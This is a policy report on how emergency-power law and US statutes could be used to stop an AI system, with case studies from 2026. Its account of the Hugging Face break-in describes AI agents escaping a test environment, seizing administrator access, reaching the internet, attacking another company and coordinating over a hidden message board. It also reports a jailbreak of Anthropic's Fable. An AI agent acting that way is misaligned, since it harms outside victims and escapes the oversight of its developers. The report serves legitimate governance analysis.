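# Constitutional theories of emergency government applied to an AI crisis

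## What is emergency government, and what would count as an AI emergency?

Emergency government is government by special legal powers during a crisis. Ordinary lawmaking is deliberately slow so that a legislature can debate a bill, the people it would affect can object, and courts can review the result. Wars, floods and epidemics do not always leave time for this, so most legal systems let the government act faster temporarily. An **emergency power** is a legal power that a government may use only in a crisis and that goes beyond, or bypasses, its ordinary powers. Examples include curfews, travel bans and the seizure of private goods.

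In 2026 the debate over emergency government extended to artificial intelligence. A government might have to stop an advanced AI system within hours, and even a hurried legislature usually needs days to pass a law. The old difficulty is that rules strict enough to prevent abuse may be too slow for the crisis, while loosening them for speed may give the government a power that it never gives up. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) observes that when a state is under attack, the rights its constitution protects can keep the government from acting effectively against enemies who would destroy those rights, and perhaps the constitution too.

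American history has long supported the fear that emergency powers, once granted, are never given back. In the 1970s, according to an essay on the history site Bunk, a Senate committee found 470 provisions in federal statutes that gave the president extraordinary powers in an emergency, along with four obsolete proclamations of emergency still in effect. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which at first let the two Houses end an emergency by their own vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not take legal action of this kind without sending it to the president for signature or veto, and Congress amended the Act to comply. Weitzman (2021) argues that, as a result, majorities in both Houses cannot take these crisis powers away, since the president can veto the attempt.

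The opposite fear, that checks make government too slow, is harder to document. It usually rests on the claim that only the executive has the information, decisiveness and speed needed in a crisis. *The Bound Executive* (2021) tested that claim against the 2020 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments in many countries continued to constrain the executive. This is evidence against the claim, but an epidemic develops over weeks, and a legislature that can act in that time might still be too slow for an event that is over by the next morning.

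### Four questions and five answers

Any scheme of emergency power has to settle four matters, and the devices in the following sections differ mainly in how they settle them.

1. **Who declares the emergency?** An official who gains power by declaring one has a reason to declare too readily. A body that must deliberate first may declare too late.
2. **On what trigger?** The trigger is the finding or event that must occur before anyone may use the power. An outsider can check whether agents have infected a thousand computers. Whether there is "a grave threat" depends on who is judging.
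3. **With which powers?** An order to switch off one model is a much smaller thing than a general authority over data centres.
4. **Who ends it?** The power may lapse on a date, the legislature may vote it away, or it may last until the official who holds it lets go.

Ferejohn and Pasquino distinguish emergency powers set out in the constitution from those a legislature delegates by ordinary statute. Article 16 of the French constitution is an example of the first kind. It lets the president take exceptional measures when a grave and immediate threat interrupts the normal working of public authorities. Under the statutory model, the executive draws its special powers from an ordinary law, and the courts can review both the law and those powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had come to rely mostly on statutes, even where their constitutions offered stronger powers.

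This distinction matters for AI because the US Constitution contains little on emergencies beyond a clause on suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. In an AI emergency, the US government would therefore almost certainly rely on statutes. Congress can write a statute to fit the danger, but the statute can then stay in force for decades without anyone reviewing it, as the committee of the 1970s discovered.

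A deeper disagreement concerns whether law can do the job at all. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* sorts the usual answers into two camps: legalists, who want every response to a crisis to be lawful and ring the powers with constraints, and extralegalists, who hold that a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law. Five ideas from that debate matter most for AI:

- Constitutional dictatorship is a temporary concentration of power, authorised by the constitution, to save the constitutional order and then restore it.
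- The state-of-exception critique is the objection that a government which suspends the legal order in the name of preserving it has escaped the law altogether.
- After-the-fact ratification means that officials act first, without authority or before they could obtain it, and the legislature approves later.
- A supermajority escalator requires a larger legislative majority for each extension of an emergency than for the last.
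- A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

All five ideas developed in response to invasions, revolts and depressions. An incident in July 2026 shows fairly concretely how an AI crisis would differ.

That month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools, running commands and reading the results, with little human direction.) OpenAI had not intended the break-in. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it meant to seal off from the internet. The agents escaped and searched for anything that would help them pass the test.

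OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the company's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, added protections, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through a flaw unknown to OpenAI. The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. During it, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

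Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system working "at machine speed", with a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and its staff did not connect their agents with the break-in until 20 July. They had shut down nearly all work on the family of models by 23 July, and they found and stopped one last version on 29 July.

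Even a government with full legal authority to order a shutdown would not have known whom to order for most of this period. Hugging Face had evidence of a crime but no suspect, and OpenAI had not recognised the suspect in its own logs. The suspect was identified a week after the break-in ended. Slow legal procedure would have been a minor obstacle by comparison, and the most useful power might have been one to require developers to report alerts like the one of 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios stated more bluntly, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

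The first difference between an AI crisis and older kinds is private control. In a war the government commands the army, and in an epidemic public laboratories do much of the counting. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. This weakens part of the traditional case for executive discretion. The president may well act faster than Congress, but he has no information of his own about a model in a company's test environment.

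The evidence is also technical, and much of it is secret. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI and says that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it notes. But OpenAI chose the dates in scope, could remove non-public information, and capped the number of verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as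 often unreliable. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. A judge or legislator asked to confirm that a trigger had been met would face the same material with less expertise, and probably with less cooperation.

Harm can also happen very fast. Thirteen hours is less time than most legislatures need to assemble. Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI crises to cascade, so a cyberattack could set off a market panic, or a broken power grid could make further attacks easier.

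None of these features is unique to AI. Banks are also private, intelligence about a coming war is secret, and ordinary computer worms have spread within hours. AI is unusual in combining all of them, and in posing a danger that may grow instead of passing. That last feature fits emergency law especially badly, because most emergency law assumes a bad period followed by a return to normal life, as when floodwater recedes. A dangerous capability in a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) does not recede, because other developers can reproduce it and the next model may exceed it. Better defences may shrink the danger over time, but nobody can say when, and a temporary power needs a date or at least an event to end on.

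Hugging Face's response to the attack bears on which emergency powers to grant, because an order shutting down all AI models would also have shut down the one it used to defend itself. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

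### Three test cases

"An AI emergency" can mean several quite different events, and a constitutional device that suits one may be useless for another. The rest of this report therefore compares the devices using the same three cases.

| Case | What happens | Time to act | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway-agent case | AI agents spread across outside computers and someone must stop them | Hours | Days, perhaps weeks with the clean-up |
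| Dangerous-release case | A model already in public use proves dangerous and the government must restrict it | Days | Weeks |
| Long-pause case | The government halts training of the most capable models | Weeks or months | Months or years, with no natural end date |

The July break-in resembles the **runaway-agent case** but was milder because OpenAI kept control of the systems on which its models ran. Although the agents sent commands to outside computers, OpenAI's staff could end the activity by shutting the work down. No single company could shut down agents that had copied themselves onto rented or hijacked machines. The government might then need to give orders to cloud providers and network operators who had done nothing wrong, before anyone could hold a hearing.

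In the **dangerous-release case**, the government knows who the developer is and has a few days to act, enough for a court or a small committee to look at the evidence. The difficulty is that many people depend on the model by then, some of them for security work like Hugging Face's. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can copy and run, an order may come too late to restrict much.

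The **long-pause case** is the least urgent but the hardest to end. A legislature can, at least in principle, pass a law within weeks or months, so the argument for bypassing it is weak at the outset. Once the pause has begun, somebody must decide when it is safe to resume, without a clear sign that the danger has passed, such as a flood receding. It is debatable whether this is an emergency at all or a hard policy choice labeled as one.

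### An emergency in rhetoric and an emergency in law

On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, declared on the Senate floor that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026) explained in the Fortune article *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law. Only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed, and the bill Sanders wants had not moved since going to committee in September. According to MeriTalk, the bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency has set safety rules. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when a Democratic majority takes over both chambers.

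The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* ran under a line in which the senator called on Donald Trump to act, but the passages it quotes from his speech are all directed at Congress. The two requests are legally very different, because an appeal to the president would ask him to declare an emergency and use powers he already has, whereas Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law. Although it uses the language of emergency, his proposal is an ordinary bill, and it describes something close to the long-pause case.

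Sanders cited both events and forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists disruptions to air travel, banking and email, a British report of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks in November, and an Australian report that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's healthcare system. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he suggested that such incidents could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". He also cited leading researchers who think human extinction is a real possibility. He granted that his critics might be right and that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". The disruptions are weak evidence unless someone shows that AI caused them. The agent intrusions are much better evidence, because both the company responsible and its victim have given detailed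 accounts of at least the July one.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the speech invoked no emergency powers but could still do damage. Its commentary groups Sanders's warning with earlier alarms over the "thinking machines" of the 1950s, the Y2K computer bug, and GPT-2, a language model that some people in 2019 thought too dangerous to release in full and that now looks basic. It argues that requiring developers to get government approval would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst, and it points to uses of AI in disaster response and public health that already make people safer. It also warns of a "boy who cried wolf" moment, in which a public that has heard the word "emergency" too often might not respond to a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack. Cato wants proper responses discussed now, including how to limit government power if anyone declares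 an AI emergency.

The historical examples in this reply are weaker than its warning about crying wolf. Y2K is an awkward precedent because firms and governments spent years repairing their software beforehand, and GPT-2 is a poor comparison because it never broke into anyone's servers. The warning, however, exposes a gap in Sanders's position. Almost any powerful technology carries some chance of disaster, so "safe rather than sorry" doesn't establish when an emergency begins. It also provides no way to tell when one is over. Cato's position has a gap too. If the danger grows gradually, there may never be a moment when it is plainly imminent, and a government that waits for one could wait too long.

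American law does not settle the disagreement between Sanders and Cato, because the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. Given the evidence Sanders offered, a president could agree with Sanders and declare one, or agree with Cato and do nothing.

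## Which existing powers could a government use to stop an AI system?

A president who declares a national emergency can use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, but would still need to find one that could be used to stop an AI system. Congress wrote none of the main candidates with AI in mind. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal research institute, examines whether the government could track and license frontier models, and the chips that train them, without new legislation. Its short answer is no. But stopping one model is a smaller task than licensing all of them, so a statute that can't support a licensing scheme might still allow the government to stop a model.

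### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more than any other emergency law. LawAI counts it as the sole or main authority in 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest.

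The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is well suited to stopping a foreign developer from selling a dangerous model to Americans. To use it against an American developer, the president needs a foreign link, most obviously the developer's customers abroad. LawAI suggests that the government could require American labs to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions overseas. President Biden took a more modest step in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, using IEEPA to have the Commerce Department draft a rule that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for cyberattacks. He did not need to declare a new emergency because the one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks was still in effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

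IEEPA's main weakness here is that it requires a foreign threat. The break-in at Hugging Face does not seem foreign, since both companies are headquartered in the United States. A president would have a better argument if agents had copied themselves onto servers abroad and were attacking from there.

IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count. In 2020, federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of these exemptions. A developer whose product sends text to its users would cite those rulings.

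### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, to get industry to make what national defence needs. Three parts remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III pays for new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers, including the power to demand information.

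The president needs no emergency declaration for any of this. To use Title I, he must deem the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

LawAI describes two ways the government could use Title I to restrict AI development. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or it could order a company to put other work ahead of training a dangerous model. Both would use a law meant to promote production to restrict it instead. Critics of Biden's order objected on similar grounds, and LawAI's memo finds their objection legally dubious. But the memo also calls this use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and notes that no administration has used the power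 to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War. The required finding is a further obstacle, because it suits scarce chips much better than a finished model, which anyone with the weights can copy.

In practice, officials have kept their use of the Defense Production Act close to its original purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they used Title I to get masks and ventilators made sooner. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes an October 2026 plan to spend $150 million under the Act to raise fuel output.

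The power to demand information fits AI more naturally. Biden's order used it to make developers report on the training of powerful models, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. It might also support a duty to report alerts like OpenAI's of 27 June. LawAI cautions that past administrations mostly used the power for one-off surveys of an industry, so a standing duty to report would be unusual.

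Title VII could also help if developers themselves wanted to pause. Competing companies that agree to slow down risk an antitrust lawsuit. Section 708 of the DPA gives them a defence if the president has approved the agreement, but it gives the government no power over a company that refuses to sign. LawAI lists a pause in the growth of training runs among the things companies might agree on.

The Act doesn't allow the government to seize a data centre. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

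Most of the DPA may expire on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap spending act (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026) moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed it the next day, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). On 3 December, the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that Congress had finished neither its spending bills nor the annual defence bill, which had included the DPA's extension a year earlier. The White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March. Unless Congress extends the DPA in that or another bill, most of the Act would be out of force if an AI emergency occurred in the second half of December.

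If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the president could still approve a pause that AI labs had chosen, but he could not use the Act to make them report what their models were doing. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements but not the power to demand information.

A longer extension is pending. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would make Title I an emergency power in the strict sense, but the limit might not restrain a president much, since the president declares national emergencies.

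### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date and does not require an emergency. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decide which goods, software and data require an export licence. BIS bases this decision on the item itself or on who might use it and for what, such as weapons development.

Export controls are the most practical of the four tools, for two reasons. First, the regulations count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so an export rule can disrupt their work even within the country. Second, BIS can require a licence for a particular export at once by sending the company an "is informed" letter. The letter it sent to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022 took effect immediately, without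 the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, discussed in the next section, also rested on export controls.

The main weakness of export rules is that they do not cover what Americans do with a model among themselves. A company that trained a dangerous system with American staff and used it only in the United States would need no licence. The rules also generally exempt software that its maker has published without restrictions, so they do not cover most openly released models.

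The First Amendment may also limit export controls. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules on encryption software because they restrained speech before publication. LawAI thinks the government might have a stronger case for controlling model weights, since they instruct a computer and no human can read them, but the question is open. A developer would have to rely on constitutional arguments like this one, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export statute from the usual court review of agency action.

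### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of the four powers that might let a president turn off computers directly. A president who proclaims a war or national emergency, and judges the step necessary for national security or defence, may close or take over radio stations. The same power covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a very wide band of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". That wording reflects a Cold War fear that enemy bombers would steer by American radio signals.

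In its memo, LawAI argues that "device" could cover most of the servers and data centres that run AI. Computers emit radiation, but few people would consider a data centre a navigational aid. LawAI says no president has used the section and considers its use for AI oversight unlikely.

The following table applies the four statutes to the three test cases.

| Statute | Runaway-agent case | Dangerous-release case | Long-pause case |
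|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Usable if the threat comes largely from abroad | Could cut off foreign customers, or American customers of a foreign model | Little reach over training at home |
| DPA | Could secure computing power for defenders and demand logs | Could demand test results | Could ration chips, on an untested reading, or protect a voluntary pause |
| Export controls | Little use once agents have spread | Strong against a closed model, weak once the weights are public | Could withhold chips from foreign developers only |
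| Section 606(c) | Could close data centres, on an untested reading | Far too blunt | Could close data centres, on an untested reading |

Existing law offers the least support in the most urgent case, when rogue agents have taken over machines at an American cloud provider. None of the four powers clearly lets a president order the provider to shut those machines down. Ordinary criminal procedure may work better, since a judge can issue a warrant within hours. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers whose owners had not removed it. But that code stayed on the same servers. Agents that kept moving to new machines would be much harder to target, and the government might need to ask for one warrant after another.

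The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has reached settlements requiring companies to delete models that they built with illegally collected data. These settlements are about as close as American law has come to abolishing a model. The cases moved at the pace of litigation, and the FTC has shown little interest in using these powers against threats to national security.

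### When a president goes beyond the statutes

A president might find all of this inadequate and act anyway, as Harry Truman did in 1952. With a strike looming during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The DPA still contained its procedure for taking property at the time, but the government told the Supreme Court that it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judges still rely on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts what presidents do into three categories:

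1. **Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus all that Congress can delegate.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
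3. **The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** His power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest ebb because Congress had provided other ways to take property and Truman had used none of them. An order to close an American data centre without any statute would probably start in the zone of twilight, since Congress has legislated little on AI. The owner's lawyers would try to move it to the lowest ebb, perhaps by pointing out that Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, or that it has considered AI shutdown bills without passing one. Neither is strong evidence of what Congress wants, as bills die for many reasons.

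The president's position would be strongest in the runaway-agent case, where events would move too fast for Congress to act, and weakest in the long-pause case. A president who stopped AI training for a year on his own authority would have to explain why he never asked Congress for a law.

### Learning Resources v. Trump

In practice, presidents nearly always claim that a statute authorises their actions, and the dispute is then over how broadly a court should read that statute. The most important recent ruling on that question is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026.

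Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, which at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods. His lawyers relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". The Court held 6–3 that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Taxing is not among the nine things IEEPA lists that a president may do. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.

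The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, under which a court will not find that Congress has delegated a power of vast economic or political significance unless the statute clearly says so. Chief Justice Roberts applied it, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

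The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that the first emergency under IEEPA, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force more than four decades later. But this passage too had only three votes, so it does not bind lower courts.

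The ruling does little to limit a president's use of IEEPA against a foreign AI model. The statute expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and the majority described the listed powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors and controlling Americans who trade with them. Barring foreign customers from an American model comes close to that description, if the threat is foreign and the exemption for informational materials does not apply.

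A president's claim to these powers is harder to defend when it gives old words a new meaning, such as reading "allocate" in the DPA as a power to license AI training, or "device" in section 606(c) as covering a data centre. Roberts took the breadth of the claimed tariff power, and the fact that no president had found it in IEEPA in half a century, as a sign that the claim went too far. The same could be said of both these readings. Kagan and the justices who joined her would not need the major questions doctrine to reject them, since they could ask, for example, whether a data centre is a navigational aid under section 606(c). The dissenters relied partly on the president's role in foreign affairs, which would give him little support against a laboratory in California.

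The government would reply that an order to stop training raises no revenue, and that Roberts thought the doctrine especially forceful because the case involved Congress's power of the purse. That difference matters but is probably not decisive. In 2022 the Court refused to read a workplace safety law as authorising a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, even though the case involved no tax and the country was in a pandemic.

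The timing of a court ruling may matter more than legal doctrine. The Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs about a year after the first ones were imposed. A three-week order against an AI model would end before any appeal, so the main check would be a trial judge willing to suspend it within days. That judge would probably be cautious about doing so if the government warned of catastrophe, regardless of the tariff ruling.

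### The European alternative

The European Union can stop an AI system using ordinary legislation rather than emergency law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

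The Commission's power is an ordinary one, like the power to recall a car with faulty brakes. The Commission can use it without declaring a crisis or suspending anyone's rights. Its order applies to one provider and one model, and the provider can challenge it in the EU's courts. Normal law stays in force throughout, so nobody has to decide when to restore it. Much of the worry about emergency powers therefore doesn't arise, although a permanent power can also be misused.

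This makes the Commission slower to act. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding promises in place of a recall. These powers suit the dangerous-release case if the response can wait a few weeks. In the runaway-agent case, withdrawing a product from the market would not remove agents from the computers they had already reached. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it offers little help with a long pause in training.

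### A president who declines to act

The president may use any of the American powers described here, but no provision obliges him to, so whether the government acts depends largely on how he sees the danger at the time. In September 2026 Axios reported that Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day he signed an accord on safety controls with six technology companies, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. His administration had used export controls against two models in June, however, so he evidently does not object to every intervention.

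Courts can do little when the executive declines to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have presumed they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. When a statute says an official "shall" act, a court can sometimes demand a proper answer, but the process is slow. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, more than seven years after campaigners first petitioned the agency. Congress could pass a law, but a president who denies the danger can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both Houses.

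The usual safeguards of emergency law (expiry dates, votes in the legislature and judicial review) restrain an executive who does too much, but they cannot force a reluctant one to act. To do that, Congress would have to impose a duty to act once some checkable event occurred, or give the decision to someone other than the president. Europe has in a sense done the latter. The Commission's power is also discretionary, but it belongs to a body of 27 commissioners, one from each member state, so a single sceptical leader cannot block its use.

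A duty to act would carry its own risk, because the event that triggers it may be harmless. A rule that halted any test after a serious monitoring alert would have stopped OpenAI's agents two weeks before the break-in. It would also have stopped every test that set off a false alarm, which would soon have given developers a motive to make their monitoring less sensitive.

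## What happened when the US government cut off two AI models in June 2026?

A president who dislikes regulating AI can still move quickly against a particular model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Trump administration was still taking credit in early June 2026 for removing constraints on American AI developers. On 12 June, its Commerce Department made one of those developers withdraw its two most capable models worldwide. The episode is probably the closest real example so far of the dangerous-release case.

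Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block the answer if a request seems to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

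The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also objected to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

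### How serious was the flaw?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not easily dismiss Amazon as hostile, since Amazon is a major investor in the company and supplies much of its computing power.

The government did not publish its reasons. The fullest public statement of its case came from David Sacks, who had previously run AI policy at the White House. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), recounts that Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable, that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the administration had imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

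Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the government at first gave it only verbal evidence. When it later reviewed Amazon's report, it found that Fable had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could get the same help from other models.

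Anthropic's account is more detailed, and outsiders could check it because it names the models. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and chose which tests to publish. Its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted, and a government might reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker would get with the same method. Anthropic itself expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Sacks's claim is harder to assess because he offered the public no evidence for it.

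### How the order ended

The two sides negotiated for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small approved group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but left the restrictions on Fable in place. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government worried mainly about who was using the technology, but it also meant officials were choosing a private company's customers.

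Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). The word "approve" is striking because no federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

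Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company made four commitments to the government as well:

- early access for official testers to its most advanced models and their safeguards, before broad release;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
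- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic said these commitments partly continued its existing practices, but Lutnick's letter seems to have made them more binding. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. The promises also cover future models, so an eighteen-day restriction on two products left the government with continuing influence over the company's later releases. Congress had no part in the agreement.

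The government also got cooperation without issuing an order. In the last full week of June, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI said it did not want such an arrangement to become the long-term default. But its closest rival had just lost its best products overnight, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

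### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, which makes a licence requirement take effect immediately and which it had used against Nvidia in 2022. Formally, the order required a licence that Anthropic did not have, rather than banning either model. Just Security notes that earlier letters dealt with sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A note in the National Law Review describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

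Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China. That is a strange basis for an order that also applied to civilians in Canada, and Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence uses it meant. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits better, but the government still has to show that a foreigner who uses Fable is receiving an export.

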